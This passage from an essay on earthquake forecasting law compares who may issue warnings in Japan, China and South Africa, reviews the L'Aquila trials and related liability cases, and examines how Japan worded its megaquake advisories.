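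The science was sound, and the council had written a sentence that Cal OES could have copied into its notice unchanged. The error first appeared in the notice. The emergency procedure that the council reviewed in March 2026 ends with the chair's email to Cal OES and lists no step in which the scientists check the public notice before its release. The agenda for the same meeting did include a sensible remedy, though it took almost ten years. A new subcommittee would work with Cal OES on the wording of advisories and on what the office may publish from the council's deliberations.

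### Exclusive rights in Italy, Japan and China

Italy divides the work much as California does. The National Institute of Geophysics and Volcanology monitors earthquakes and informs the Department of Civil Protection, which speaks to the public. Unlike in California, however, the institute's weekly forecasts stay inside the government, so newspapers can't check whether the department quotes them correctly.

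Japanese law reserves warnings for one agency. Under Japanese Law Translation's *Meteorological Service Act* (1952, with amendments up to 2025), the Japan Meteorological Agency "must give suitable forecasts and warnings for general use." Under Article 23, "any person other than the Japan Meteorological Agency must not give warnings" of dangerous weather, tsunamis, floods or earthquake shaking, unless a cabinet order makes an exception. The penalty is a fine of up to 500,000 yen. Since the end of May 2026 the agency has also been able to name violators publicly, a change that followed false emergency warnings online, according to the private forecasting company Weathernews (2026).

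The Act treats forecasts more leniently than warnings, which it defines as forecasts that a serious disaster may occur. A private company may publish forecasts if it gets a license. The Japan Meteorological Agency explains in *予報業務の許可並びに予報業務の目的及び範囲の変更の認可に関する審査基準の一部改正について*, a note on its licensing standards, that licensing is meant to keep technically unfounded information from causing confusion. When it wrote the note, it had licensed 67 businesses to forecast earthquake shaking. The agency's *予報業務の許可等に付す条件*, a list of license conditions, bars these companies from using any name that people could confuse with an official warning. They must also tell customers that their forecasts may differ from the agency's alerts.

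In return for its exclusive right to issue warnings, the agency must set the criteria for its highest grade of warning in advance, consult the prefectural governors, and publish the criteria. When the agency issues a warning, the national broadcaster must air it immediately.

Yet none of this prevents anyone in Japan from predicting an earthquake. The Act's rules on earthquake forecasts and warnings cover only shaking from a fault movement that has already occurred. This limit is clearer in the Japanese wording in Gihyo's *気象関連法令集* (2021), a collection of weather laws, than in the English translation. The exclusive right therefore applies to the alerts that reach people seconds before the ground moves. Someone who announces a magnitude 8 earthquake for next month breaks no rule in this Act. If the agency's director-general finds a risk of a great earthquake in certain designated regions,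 the Act requires an immediate report to the prime minister. The agency's public advisory of August 2024 followed a separate procedure.

China regulates the statements that Japan's Act leaves unregulated. The National People's Congress's *中华人民共和国防震减灾法* (1997), the country's law on earthquake disasters, revised in 2008, sets up a single system for releasing predictions. The State Council, China's cabinet, publishes national predictions, and provincial governments publish those for their own territory. For everyone else, Article 29 provides, in translation, that "no organization or individual may spread earthquake prediction opinions to the public." It makes an exception for research on long-term and medium-term trends. The State Council's *地震预报管理条例* (1998), a decree on managing predictions, defines medium-term as one or two years ahead and short-term as within three months. The exception therefore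 doesn't cover predictions for the next few days or weeks, when a public warning would be most useful.

Anyone who believes an earthquake is coming must report it in writing to the authorities, who have to register the report and issue a receipt. The authorities also hold regular meetings to weigh predictions and reports of odd phenomena. But the law doesn't require them to tell the public what they received or why they rejected it. Scientists who go public anyway face disciplinary action, and the police can punish people whose earthquake rumors disturb public order. The decree also restricts sending predictions abroad.

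California's plan could also use two practical features of the decree. When a short-term prediction expires without an earthquake, the government that issued it must publicly cancel or extend it and deal with the consequences. If strong new signs appear while a short-term prediction is in force, a city or county government may publish its own prediction for the next 48 hours without waiting for the province, whose approval could come too late.

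### South Africa's weather bill

South Africa's government tried to create a similar monopoly on severe-weather warnings. Its bill would have made it a crime to issue a severe-weather or air-pollution warning without written permission from the South African Weather Service. A first offense could have brought a fine of 5 million rand, five years in prison, or both, and a second offense twice as much. TimesLIVE's *New weather bill set for parliament* (2011) quotes the official reason, to ensure "that there is only one authoritative voice." In Politicsweb's *Why Weather Service Amendment Bill is necessary*, the responsible department defended the bill as protection against false and hoax warnings, which it said had already caused panic and injury.

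Opponents called the bill draconian. Their statement on Politicsweb, *Weather Service Act Amendment*, also objected to a clause that would have punished anyone who harmed the weather service, even through negligence. Critics who pointed out a bad forecast might have had reason to fear that clause. IOL's *Controversial weather bill canned* reports that environmental groups argued the bill would stop people from sharing information about dangerous weather, and that the government withdrew it.

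A revised bill later passed the National Assembly with the support of every party and became law. IOL's *Weather bill changes passed* reports that anyone who knowingly issued a false or misleading warning still faced up to 5 million rand or five years in prison for a first conviction. According to the People's Assembly record of the debate, a speaker for the governing party explained that a court could also order an offender to pay for the losses a warning had caused. Whether a person knowingly lied is a better test than whether they had permission, because it leaves room for someone who is sincere but wrong. But the bill still called the weather service the "single authoritative voice," and a farmer who sees a flood coming may hesitate to warn others for fear of how a court would interpret that phrase.

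### Is one voice better than several?

The best argument for a single issuer is practical. Funasaki, Nakamura and two colleagues at the Japan Meteorological Agency write in *Earthquake Information for Disaster mitigation* that a scientifically established method is not enough for issuing forecasts to the public. The issuer also needs people on duty around the clock, a clear basis for each statement, a reliable way to deliver it, and recipients who understand it and know what to do. Few university seismologists could meet those conditions, and an individual posting predictions on a website could not. A permanent agency can also learn from its mistakes, and the public knows whom to blame for them.

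But giving one agency a monopoly on warnings doesn't automatically make it accountable. South Africa's first bill would have relieved the weather service of most liability for doing its job badly or not doing it, while barring everyone else from issuing warnings. Japan's Act is fairer in this respect because the agency with the exclusive right to warn also has a duty to do so and must publish the criteria for its gravest warnings.

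Governments also say that a monopoly on warnings prevents panic. The China Earthquake Administration moved to regulate who may release warnings because "inexact earthquake warnings may panic the public" (Wang Qian, 2013, *Quake warning system in the works*, China Daily). Nobody has shown that inexact warnings often cause panic. California has published small earthquake probabilities for decades, and the problem in 2016 was a wrong number that understated the danger.

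Contradictory messages are a real problem, and the two official versions in 2016 must have puzzled anyone who saw both. But the disagreement showed that one of them had to be wrong, and a monopoly on warnings would have left only the wrong one. The council had no channel to the public, so the correct figures reached people through the US Geological Survey, and the state acted after a newspaper had reported the mistake. Under a rule like China's, the survey's summary would almost certainly have been illegal, because the survey was neither the national cabinet nor a provincial government.

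A single issuer wouldn't have made the language uniform either. McBride and colleagues found that journalists covering the swarm used "probability," "likelihood," "chance" and "possibility" interchangeably and wrote in more general terms than the scientists. A government can control journalists' wording only by controlling the press, and China's decree requires the media to follow official predictions.

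A chain of approvals also takes time, and earthquake probabilities fall fastest in the first hours. California's council only has to hold a phone call, but when it met in 2016, half a day or more had passed since the largest shocks. In China, an ordinary prediction goes through a consultation meeting, then an expert review, then the government. The State Council has to approve a short-term prediction for Beijing before the city may publish it. The decree lets officials skip the expert review in an emergency, but a provincial government still has to decide.

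Political interest is the hardest problem to fix with better procedures. The Chinese decree requires reviewers to judge a prediction's scientific merit and likelihood together with the social and economic effects of releasing it. Officials need to consider those effects before they close factories, but when one review covers both the science and the effects, the public cannot tell whether a prediction was rejected because it was unconvincing or because releasing it would be disruptive. With an independent panel of the kind that the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting recommended, scientists could settle the probability before anyone discussed the effects of announcing it.

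### What happens when outsiders predict earthquakes

These laws mainly aim to stop unofficial predictors, and Iben Browning is as strong an example as any of why. He had a doctorate in zoology and sold a business newsletter. He predicted a disastrous earthquake at New Madrid, Missouri, on December 3, 1990, because a supposed 179-year tidal cycle would peak that day, 179 years after a series of huge earthquakes there. In October the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council, the federal counterpart of California's panel, found that his prediction had no scientific basis. According to Oregon State University, the experts' rejection made the story bigger, and more than 30 television and radio vans drove into New Madrid. Schools let the children out and the town canceled its Christmas parade, but no earthquake came.

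A monopoly on earthquake warnings, enforced against both Browning and the broadcasters, would probably have prevented most of this, which an expert verdict weeks in advance failed to do. But the damage was modest: some lost school days, a canceled parade and a good deal of anxiety. Browning lost his reputation over the mistake.

Allowing only qualified scientists to issue earthquake warnings would not prevent every false alarm. Brian Brady would have qualified. He was a geophysicist at the US Bureau of Mines, he had published his theory in a peer-reviewed journal, and a respected colleague at the US Geological Survey supported him. He predicted an earthquake above magnitude 9 off Peru, most likely on June 28, 1981. Peru asked the US government for its opinion, and the national council rejected the prediction in January 1981. Officials at the US Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance still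 sided with Brady, and his supporters compared the council's meeting to a trial and execution. John Filson of the US Geological Survey was in Lima on June 28 to reassure people, and the predicted earthquake did not occur.

Brady's case shows that credentials are a poor substitute for examining the evidence. It also shows that parts of a government can disagree. A law that allowed only the government to issue warnings would have had to specify which of two federal offices could do so. The council helped by examining the prediction months before the predicted date, which it could do without the power to silence Brady.

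Giampaolo Giuliani, the technician who made the radon predictions at L'Aquila, is a harder case because the danger really had risen. The International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting found no evidence that he had given the authorities a valid prediction of the main earthquake, so officials had good reason to say that nobody should rely on him. But they also reported him to the police for spreading alarm, and he had to take his findings off the internet.

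Silencing Giuliani did not tell residents how likely a large earthquake was. A predictor can be wrong about the day and the method even in a month when the probability is many times its usual value. Officials who respond only to the prediction leave that probability out. This omission helped produce the false reassurance at L'Aquila. The same wish to calm people led officials to call the expert meeting six days before the earthquake, over which the participants were later put on trial.

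In New Madrid, an unofficial false alarm closed schools. In L'Aquila, official control of the message helped leave people falsely reassured shortly before a deadly earthquake. Two cases can't show how often either happens, and nobody knows how many L'Aquila residents would have slept elsewhere if they had heard a better forecast. But the cases suggest that a government should worry at least as much about its own reassurances as about alarms raised by others.

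Japan's license conditions suggest a more limited exclusive right. Private companies that forecast shaking may publish numbers that differ from the agency's, as long as they disclose the difference and don't use the names of its warnings. A similar rule in California in 2016 would have reserved the title "earthquake advisory" for Cal OES and left the US Geological Survey free to publish the figures that exposed the mistake. It would not have stopped Browning, who drew television crews to New Madrid without an official title.

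## Can forecasters be held liable for a warning or a reassurance?

China, Japan and South Africa threaten to punish people who issue warnings without permission. But in the most famous prosecution in seismology, Italian prosecutors charged six scientists and a civil protection official with manslaughter for reassuring people who then died in their homes in the L'Aquila earthquake. A court convicted all seven in 2012. Higher courts later acquitted the scientists and upheld the official's conviction with a shorter sentence, mainly because he was the one who had told the public there was no danger.

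### Six days in L'Aquila

The small earthquakes began in December 2008 and became more frequent. In *Disastri naturali e responsabilità penale*, a legal study of the case, Crispi (2018) counts about 50 in January, at least 60 in February and more than 100 in March. One of the strongest so far, at magnitude 4.1, struck on March 30. Giampaolo Giuliani's predictions had added to the alarm, and that day the regional civil protection office tried to end it by announcing that it expected no more shocks, a prediction in the strict sense that no seismologist could have supported.

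Guido Bertolaso, who ran the national Department of Civil Protection, called a meeting of experts in L'Aquila for the next day. He later testified that he wanted to calm people and carry out a "media operation." The evening before, he told a regional official by phone that the experts would say a hundred small shocks were better than silence, because they released energy. Investigators in an unrelated inquiry recorded the call.

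The experts, who were members or guests of Italy's Major Risks Commission, met for about an hour on March 31. According to Eos, they concluded that a major earthquake was unlikely but that they could not rule one out. Giulio Selvaggi, who directed the National Earthquake Center, showed a map with L'Aquila in the color for the highest hazard. *The L'Aquila sentences* (2015), published in the European Physical Society's EPS News, adds that the experts thought the short-term risk of a large earthquake was no greater than before. Their conclusion about short-term risk is hard to defend because the later ETAS estimates, though at most 1 in 10,000 a day, were well above the background probability.

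Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, recorded a television interview a few hours before the meeting, and the station broadcast it afterward. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* quotes him as saying that scientists had told him there was "no danger because there is an ongoing discharge of energy." The theory is wrong, because it would take a thousand or more shocks like the one on March 30 to release as much energy as one magnitude 6.3 earthquake. At the press conference after the meeting, De Bernardinis did not correct himself, and added that he expected nothing stronger than the shocks people had already felt.

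Families in L'Aquila traditionally left the house after a strong shock, in case a stronger one followed. On the night of April 5, shocks came at 10:48 p.m. and 12:39 a.m., neither stronger than the March 30 shock. This seemed to confirm what De Bernardinis had said, and many people stayed indoors. The magnitude 6.3 earthquake struck at 3:32 a.m., killing 309 people and injuring about 1,600.

### The charge and the first verdict

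Prosecutors accused the seven defendants of making an "approximate, generic and ineffective" assessment of the risk and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory" information, not of failing to predict the earthquake. They named 37 people who had died and five who had been hurt, and alleged that these people had stayed indoors solely because of what the defendants said and did. The judgment of the city's court, the Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), reproduces the charge in full.

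In October 2012, Judge Marco Billi sentenced each defendant to six years in prison, two more than the prosecutors had requested. Physics World's *L'Aquila verdict quashed* reports that Billi, in his 943 pages of reasons, criticized the defendants' "conscious and uncritical" part in Bertolaso's media operation. He found a causal link for 29 of the deaths but not for eight others, which are listed in the index of the Tribunale di L'Aquila judgment.

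Billi accepted that nobody can predict an earthquake, but he held that experts can analyze the risk of one, and that these experts had done so superficially. According to Science Chronicle (2016), he also faulted them for ignoring a 1995 paper's forecast of a major earthquake at L'Aquila by 2015.

He then had to connect their words to the deaths. Italian lawyers call this link psychic causation. A statement changes what people believe, the belief changes what they do, and their actions expose them to harm. An anthropologist hired by the prosecution offered a theory that official information strongly influences behavior when science supports it. Billi relied on this theory and treated it as a scientific law.

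Crispi collects Italian legal scholars' objections. One, that nobody can foresee the risk of an event without foreseeing the event itself, is wrong because it ignores the difference between a forecast and a prediction. A better objection is that Billi appointed no independent experts, so he never established what a competent assessment on March 31 would have concluded. If such an assessment had put the chance at 1 in 10,000 a day, many residents might have heard it and gone to bed as usual.

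### The prosecution's best argument and the defense

The prosecution's best argument hardly depended on seismology. L'Aquila's residents already had a custom of spending a few uncomfortable hours outdoors as a precaution, which required no forecast. The prosecutors argued that officials who claimed the support of science persuaded residents to give up this custom. To prove this, they needed to show only that people would have kept to it if nobody had reassured them.

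The most awkward evidence against the scientists was their silence at the meeting. Franco Barberi, the volcanologist who chaired it, had asked the others what they thought of the idea that small shocks discharge energy, and none of them replied. According to the news report *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six*, the prosecutor Romolo Como told the appeal court that the scientists weren't "four mates in a bar" but "an official commission."

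The scientists' lawyers answered that nobody had proved a clear link between the meeting and what residents did, that the scientists were not responsible for De Bernardinis's statements, and that the scientists' own opinions had been correct. The defense also argued that the victims' free choice broke the chain of causation, but the judges rejected this argument. People who act on information are still making a choice, but the information can be one of its causes.

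Como was right that an expert panel should reject a false theory when its chairman asks about it. If one of the scientists had done so, De Bernardinis might have corrected himself an hour later. But the scientists' silence is weak evidence of manslaughter, because residents did not know about it. They heard an interview that De Bernardinis had recorded before the meeting.

### Why the official's conviction covered only 13 deaths

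On November 10, 2014, three appeal judges acquitted the six scientists and cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years, which they suspended. They judged each defendant on his own words. They found no evidence that the science of the time would have supported a different assessment. They also held that the experts' duty was to advise the civil protection department, whose job was to inform the public. One of the scientists had also given interviews, but he said only that nobody can predict earthquakes, and no witness mentioned his words as a reason for staying indoors.

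De Bernardinis was not a seismologist, but he had spoken about seismology before hearing from the experts and had presented a false theory as good news. The judges said he should have listened to the experts first and then published their opinion.

On causation, the appeal judges discarded the anthropologist's theory because nobody had tested it and it had no known error rate. They started instead from common experience, which suggests that people tend to believe an official body when scientists appear to support it. That made the prosecution's account plausible, but it did not prove what had happened in any particular home. For each victim, the judges used the testimony of relatives and friends to decide:

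- whether the person had usually left the house after a shock,
- whether they had heard De Bernardinis's statements and found them reassuring,
- whether this had decided their choice that night, and
- whether they would otherwise still have been outside at 3:32 a.m.

The judges found the evidence strong enough to convict him over 13 of the 29 deaths. They had a reasonable doubt about the other 16, so they acquitted him of those, even though he had made the same statements to the whole city.

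The Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for such cases, confirmed the six acquittals on November 20, 2015 (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and upheld De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015). In its reasons, quoted in Cavallo's *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* (2016), the court wrote that scientific inquiry must be completely free and that a scientist's responsibility to society begins when the work becomes public. It held civil protection bodies to a stricter standard, requiring them to be scientifically correct, clear and unambiguous when they inform people about a danger.

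Many Italian legal scholars think De Bernardinis should have been acquitted too. They argue that a manslaughter conviction requires that he could have foreseen the deaths, not just that people would feel reassured. The appeal court had reasoned that nobody could exclude a strong shock. Crispi objects that this doesn't make a strong shock foreseeable. That is a fair criticism of the court's wording, but the conviction can be better justified by the custom of going outside, which existed to protect people from this rare event. Anyone who persuades a frightened city to abandon such a precaution can foresee the harm it was meant to prevent, even if that harm is unlikely on any given night.

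The scholars also point out that De Bernardinis told viewers he was speaking as an operational official, not a scientist. But he attributed his main claim to the scientific community, which weakens this point.

Later civil rulings have been less favorable to the victims. L'Indipendente's *Terremoto dell'Aquila, nessun risarcimento per gli studenti morti* (2024) describes an appeal ruling that denied compensation for the deaths of a group of students, and a 2022 ruling that put 30% of the fault on the victims. Italian courts have therefore attributed residents' staying indoors that night both to official negligence and to the residents' own carelessness.

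### Wrong forecasts in the United States

American courts have mostly refused to examine whether a government forecast was good enough. In November 1980 two fishing boats left Hyannis, Massachusetts, after hearing a National Weather Service forecast of good weather. They met winds of more than 70 knots and waves of 30 to 40 feet, and four men died. A buoy in the area had a faulty wind sensor, and a trial judge decided that with good data the forecasters would have predicted the storm in time for the boats to turn back. He awarded damages to the families.

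The First Circuit reversed that decision in *Brown v. United States* (1986). Federal law allows people to sue the government for negligence, except over "discretionary functions," meaning choices that the law leaves to an agency's judgment. The court held that forecasting is one of these. Otherwise, it reasoned, an expert could testify after every bad storm that the government should have bought more buoys or faster computers. In a footnote about a similar case, it asked whether a coast guard official with money for only one warning buoy would place it and risk heavy damages, or place none and be safe from lawsuits.

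Courts have ruled the same way in other cases. A US Department of Justice brief in *United States Aviation Underwriters, Inc. v. United States* cites a case in which the weather service could not be sued for failing to warn of riptides. In 2009 the Eleventh Circuit counted "the dangers of over warning" among the policy concerns that forecasters have to weigh. The protection is not absolute, though. When the Supreme Court declined to review the fishermen's case, *Brown v. United States* (1987), Justice Byron White objected that other appeals courts had allowed lawsuits over how agencies allocate their resources.

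The First Circuit also distinguished a poor forecast from a false statement of fact. In an earlier case, the Coast Guard had let a lighthouse go dark while its official list still showed it as working, and the Supreme Court held that the government could be liable. De Bernardinis's interview partly resembled that list, because he gave an opinion about the future but also made a factual claim about what scientists had told him. The comparison is limited because the American rule concerns money the government might owe and does not protect an individual from a criminal charge.

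### The volcano case in New Zealand

On December 9, 2019, the volcano Whakaari (White Island) erupted with 47 people on it, killing 22. WorkSafe, New Zealand's workplace safety regulator, charged ten organizations and won convictions against seven, including GNS Science, the government-owned institute that monitors the country's volcanoes and publishes their alert levels.

GNS was convicted on a charge concerning the helicopter pilots who flew its scientists to the island and waited there while they worked, not over its public alerts. A court dismissed the main charge, and GNS pleaded guilty to a reduced version of the one about the pilots, which GNS Science's *Whakaari Update* describes as unrelated to the events of the day of the eruption.

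Before each visit to Whakaari, GNS assessed the risk for its own staff and marked areas they should avoid. According to the District Court of New Zealand's *WorkSafe New Zealand v Institute of Geological Nuclear Sciences Limited* (2024), these assessments contained far more information than the public alerts, and GNS had no formal process for sharing them with the pilots. After a near miss at another volcano in 2012, consultants had recommended risk assessments for pilots, but GNS decided separate ones were unnecessary for Whakaari.

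The scientists did talk to the pilots informally before or during flights. GNS said some of these talks had covered the full risk but accepted that others probably had not. Nobody kept records, so the judge could not establish how often the pilots had been told too little. He set a starting fine of NZ$90,000, then cut it by 40% to NZ$54,000 for the institute's guilty plea, good record and cooperation.

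The judge noted that an eruption was unlikely on any given day but very likely to seriously harm anyone on the island when it came. A forecaster in that position can correctly estimate a low probability and still break the law by not sharing it with the people at risk. GNS committed its offense even though no pilot was hurt, but De Bernardinis would not have faced a manslaughter charge without the earthquake.

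### What the threat of punishment does to forecasters

Ian Main, a seismologist at the University of Edinburgh, told Scientific American that the fear of prosecution "would discourage giving honest opinion." This is plausible, but there is little evidence of how the trial affected scientists in Italy. EPS News reported in 2015 that some had become overly cautious, leading to false or exaggerated alarms, but it gave no examples. Italy began producing weekly earthquake forecasts the year after the convictions and has kept them within the government, though it may have done so for reasons other than the trial.

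The final ruling could also encourage excessive warnings. In a 2010 judgment on deadly mudslides at Sarno, the Court of Cassation had required officials to assume the most destructive outcome possible. It retreated from that standard in the L'Aquila case, and the legal scholar Domenico Notaro welcomes the change in *Colpa informativa e cautele autoprotettive nelle zone ad alto rischio sismico* (Amato, Amato and colleagues, 2017), a round table on the case. But he worries that officials will still feel pressure to be extremely cautious whenever the science is uncertain.

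Scientists have a different incentive. The acquittals protect what they tell each other and the civil protection department, but scientists can still be taken to court for anything they say in public. Their legally safest course is therefore to say nothing publicly, or to say only that earthquakes are unpredictable. The scientist who went on television after the meeting was safe because he said only that. But the statement is true every day of the year, so residents can't use it to judge whether this week is different.

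This division of roles makes clear who is accountable for a public statement, but it can also leave the experts unable to correct one, as California's council found in 2016. Lucile Jones told Physics World that the acquittals were appropriate but that seismologists should not feel vindicated. "We need to take responsibility for how the information is communicated," she said. After the Italian ruling, scientists who follow her advice take on a legal risk that they could avoid by staying silent.

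### Punishing false alarms and false reassurances

Laws against false alarms, such as South Africa's, usually punish the statement whether or not anyone is hurt. A false reassurance usually leads to prosecution only if a disaster follows, which is rare by definition. If officials gave the same interview as De Bernardinis during a hundred different earthquake swarms, they would probably never be prosecuted.

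The effect on an official who thinks only of personal consequences is easy to calculate. Let P be the probability of the disaster, A the penalty for a false alarm and R the penalty for a reassurance that turns out to be wrong. Both penalties can include public blame as well as legal punishment. Someone who warns can expect to lose (1 − P) × A on average, and someone who reassures can expect to lose P × R. Warning is the safer choice for the official only when:

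P × R > (1 − P) × A

For an official to prefer warning at a probability of 1%, the penalty for a wrong reassurance (R) has to be more than 99 times the penalty for a false alarm (A), and at 1 in 10,000 it has to be about 10,000 times as large. If courts and newspapers treat the two errors as roughly equal, an official facing a small probability will always reassure people. A prison sentence for a wrong reassurance can reverse this, but the official may then warn of dangers that don't justify any precaution. The inequality does not include what the precaution costs the public or what it would save, so the official's personal threshold would match the cost–loss threshold only by luck.

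Officials could avoid both errors by publishing the probability itself. But none of the courts in the L'Aquila, fishermen's and Whakaari cases had to assess a published probability, so forecasters can't be sure how a judge would treat a 1% forecast after a disaster.

### Immunity and written records

A law could protect anyone who assesses a danger in good faith. Such a law would have spared the six scientists years of trials, but it would probably have protected De Bernardinis too. The courts convicted him of negligence, not of lying, and he may well have believed what he said. The same law would protect the head of an AI company who sincerely told the public that a model was safe without first asking the people who had tested it.

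A narrower immunity would be better. It would cover experts for assessments within their own field, including mistaken ones, and officials who report those assessments accurately. An official who spoke on television before hearing from the experts would have no protection. The Italian courts eventually made a similar distinction, but with a statute, experts would know the rule before they gave their advice.

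Victims can be compensated even when individual officials are immune. The Italian courts also held the prime minister's office financially liable for failing to supervise De Bernardinis. For most negligent statements, making the state pay is better than imprisoning an official, because the families receive something and forecasters have less reason to keep quiet. Under the American rule, which is harsher on victims, the fishermen's families lost their damages.

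Written records would help under any of these rules. The conclusions of the L'Aquila meeting became public only after the earthquake. If the civil protection department had published them on the evening of the meeting, residents could have seen that the experts had not ruled out a major earthquake and that De Bernardinis's "no danger" went well beyond their advice. California's council could point to its memo in 2016, but GNS had no such evidence of what its staff had told the pilots.

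Records can also be used against the people who write them. The charge in L'Aquila cited the meeting's minutes as one of the ways the defendants had misinformed the authorities and the public. Experts who expect a prosecutor to read their minutes have a reason to keep them bland. A government that wants its experts to put a frank probability in writing, and to record any disagreement among them, should therefore give them legal protection before it asks.

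## How should a one-in-a-hundred warning be worded?

Once experts have put a small probability in writing, an official has to turn it into a message that people can use. The Japan Meteorological Agency has done this three times since August 2024, each time after a large offshore earthquake had raised the chance of a much larger one to about 1% or less. The larger earthquake didn't happen in the week after any of these advisories. The best record of how people understood and responded to them comes from the first, for the Nankai Trough.

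### The first Nankai Trough advisory

The Nankai Trough, an undersea trench running about 800 kilometers along Japan's Pacific coast, produces earthquakes of magnitude 8 or 9. The worst could kill 323,000 people, according to a government estimate cited in an Associated Press report by Yamaguchi (2024), *Japan's first-ever megaquake advisory brings worry and confusion*.

Since 2019 Japan has had two public alert levels for the Nankai earthquake zone, an "advisory" and a more serious "warning." As Fukushima (2024) explains in *On the alert issued on 8 August 2024 against Nankai megathrust earthquakes*, an earthquake of moment magnitude at least 7.0 but below 8.0 triggers an advisory if it strikes where a great earthquake could start. A magnitude 8 earthquake triggers a warning. After a warning, residents of designated areas evacuate for a week under the guideline of the Cabinet Office (2019).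 After an advisory, they are asked only to check their preparations and stay alert while carrying on with daily life.

Experts have less to argue about when the trigger for a warning is fixed in advance. On August 8, 2024, a magnitude 7.1 earthquake struck near the western end of the trough at 4:42 p.m. The agency announced an investigation at 5:00, its expert panel met at 5:30, and it issued the advisory at 7:15, according to its Osaka office. In 2016, California's council took 25 hours to hold its phone call.

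In the headline of its press release, the agency described a new large earthquake as relatively more likely than in normal times. It added that this was "not an indication that a major earthquake will definitely occur" in a specific period, as translated in Inquirer's *Japan's 'megaquake' warning*.

The headline contained no number, but the agency had one. It came from worldwide records of how often an earthquake of moment magnitude 7.0 or more leads to one of 7.8 or more within seven days. That had happened after six of 1,437 earthquakes, or 0.4%. The government's long-term estimate at the time was a 70% to 80% chance of a great Nankai earthquake in 30 years. Taking 75% and spreading it evenly over 1,565 weeks gives the background probability:

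1 − (1 − 0.75)^(1/1,565) = 0.089%, or about 1 in 1,100 a week

gain = 0.4% ÷ 0.089% = 4.5

This agrees with the panel's remark that the probability had risen "several times," which Bernama carried from Kyodo News.

A worldwide average doesn't account for where on the trough the earthquake struck. Toda, Stein and Sevilgen (2024) pointed out in *Japan's magnitude 7.1 shock triggers megaquake warning* that earthquakes of about magnitude 7 have struck the same area every 25 to 30 years, probably without setting off a great one. They thought a great earthquake highly unlikely, but would have called an advisory "eminently justified" if the shock had struck the part of the fault that broke in 1944 and 1946. Their objection is reasonable. The agency could have kept its fixed trigger and stated the worldwide figure, while adding that some experts thought it too high for this location.

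### What people did that week

The Fire and Disaster Management Agency told 707 municipalities to review their response measures and evacuation plans. Railways slowed their trains slightly, and beaches closed during one of Japan's busiest holiday weeks. The seaside town of Shirahama shut its outdoor hot springs and parks for a week and canceled its fireworks, while hotels in Matsuyama received hundreds of cancellations. Shoppers emptied shelves even in Tokyo, which was outside the area at risk. Shinya Kudo, a caregiver in his 60s, told Yamaguchi that he didn't know how to prepare "and to still live normally like the experts tell us."

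The message also changed as others repeated it. The Aichi Prefecture governor's English notice, *Regarding the Nankai Trough Earthquake (Megaquake warning)* (Omura, 2024), used the name of the higher alert for the lower one. A foreign resident who looked up the official levels would have read that a "warning" means evacuation for some people. Like California's wrong magnitude in 2016, this error appeared after the scientists had finished their work.

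Ohtani and Hayashi, in *Effectiveness Evaluation of the Nankai Trough Earthquake Extra Information*, measured the response more systematically. They had surveyed people about the system in July 2023, before its first use, and repeated the survey online on August 20–22, 2024, just after the advisory ended. The second survey covered 3,200 people in eight prefectures, and the results come from the 2,800 outside Tokyo. Respondents could choose more than one action:

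| Response to the advisory | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Got information from television | 47.0% |
| Checked food or fuel supplies | 26.5% |
| Did nothing | 24.7% |
| Checked emergency bag | 23.0% |
| Talked with family about a large earthquake | 18.9% |
| Bought food or fuel | 14.5% |
| Checked or secured furniture | 5.5% |
| Slept in a safer part of the home | 5.2% |

Sleeping away from a heavy wardrobe takes almost no effort, so it easily passes the cost–loss test at a probability of 0.4%. Yet about one person in 20 did it, while whole towns gave up a week of holiday income.

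Ohtani and Hayashi conclude that the advisory had little effect on preparedness, but their figures can be read slightly more favorably. Between the surveys, the share of households with emergency drinking water rose from 52.7% to 64.6%, and the share with emergency food rose from 42.0% to 52.1%. The deadly Noto earthquake of January 2024 may have caused some of the increase. But if the advisory caused even half of it, that is a respectable result for a week of publicity.

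### What people thought the advisory meant

In 2023, more than 60% of respondents thought an advisory would mean at least a 50% chance of a great earthquake within a week. In 2024, about 30% said they had thought so when they heard the real advisory. Those people overestimated the chance by a factor of more than 100.

Even that improvement may be partly due to hindsight, which Ohtani and Hayashi suspect changed people's memories, since they answered the second survey knowing that no great earthquake had come. Ohtani and Hayashi cite a University of Tokyo survey from August 9–11, while the advisory was in force, in which 30% of people expected a large earthquake and another 44.8% expected a smaller one. They count both groups as having misunderstood, but the second group's expectation was reasonable because smaller aftershocks were almost certain. The 30% is more worrying because the agency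 and the newspapers had been repeating from the start that the chance was about one in several hundred.

The long-term estimate probably added to the confusion. News reports put the 70% to 80% chance within 30 years beside the statement that the probability was now "higher than normal." A reader could easily conclude that the chance was now above 80%. Yoneko Oshima, whom Yamaguchi interviewed near a Tokyo train station, remembered the 30-year figure and added, "but it could be tomorrow."

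### The advisories for northern Japan

Japan introduced a similar advisory in December 2022 for its northern coast, along Hokkaido and Sanriku. The agency first used it at 2:00 a.m. on December 9, 2025, less than three hours after a magnitude 7.5 earthquake off Aomori, according to the Headquarters for Earthquake Research Promotion's *Earthquake Offshore East of Aomori Prefecture on December 8*. Officials put the chance of a magnitude 8 or larger earthquake at about 1% (Nagy, 2025, *Japan issues advisory for a possible megaquake following 7.5-magnitude temblor*).

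That morning, in *Press Conference by Prime Minister TAKAICHI Sanae on the Earthquake*, Takaichi (2025) told residents that a large earthquake was more likely than normal but that "it remains uncertain" whether one would occur. She asked them to stay ready to evacuate for "the next week or so" while continuing their social and economic activities. Her opening statement made the period, the uncertainty and the action clear but left out the 1% figure. The English notice for people in Sendai in SenTIA's *Please be careful of subsequent Earthquake* (2025) was vaguer. It warned that there "might be another strong earthquake," which is true after any large one.

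The agency issued a second northern advisory after a magnitude 7.7 earthquake on April 20, 2026. Nippon.com's *Earthquake Advisory* (2026) explained it better than most official notices did, saying that the chance of a large earthquake had risen from its usual level of about 0.1% to 1%, that the advisory covered 182 municipalities, and that an earthquake was not certain.

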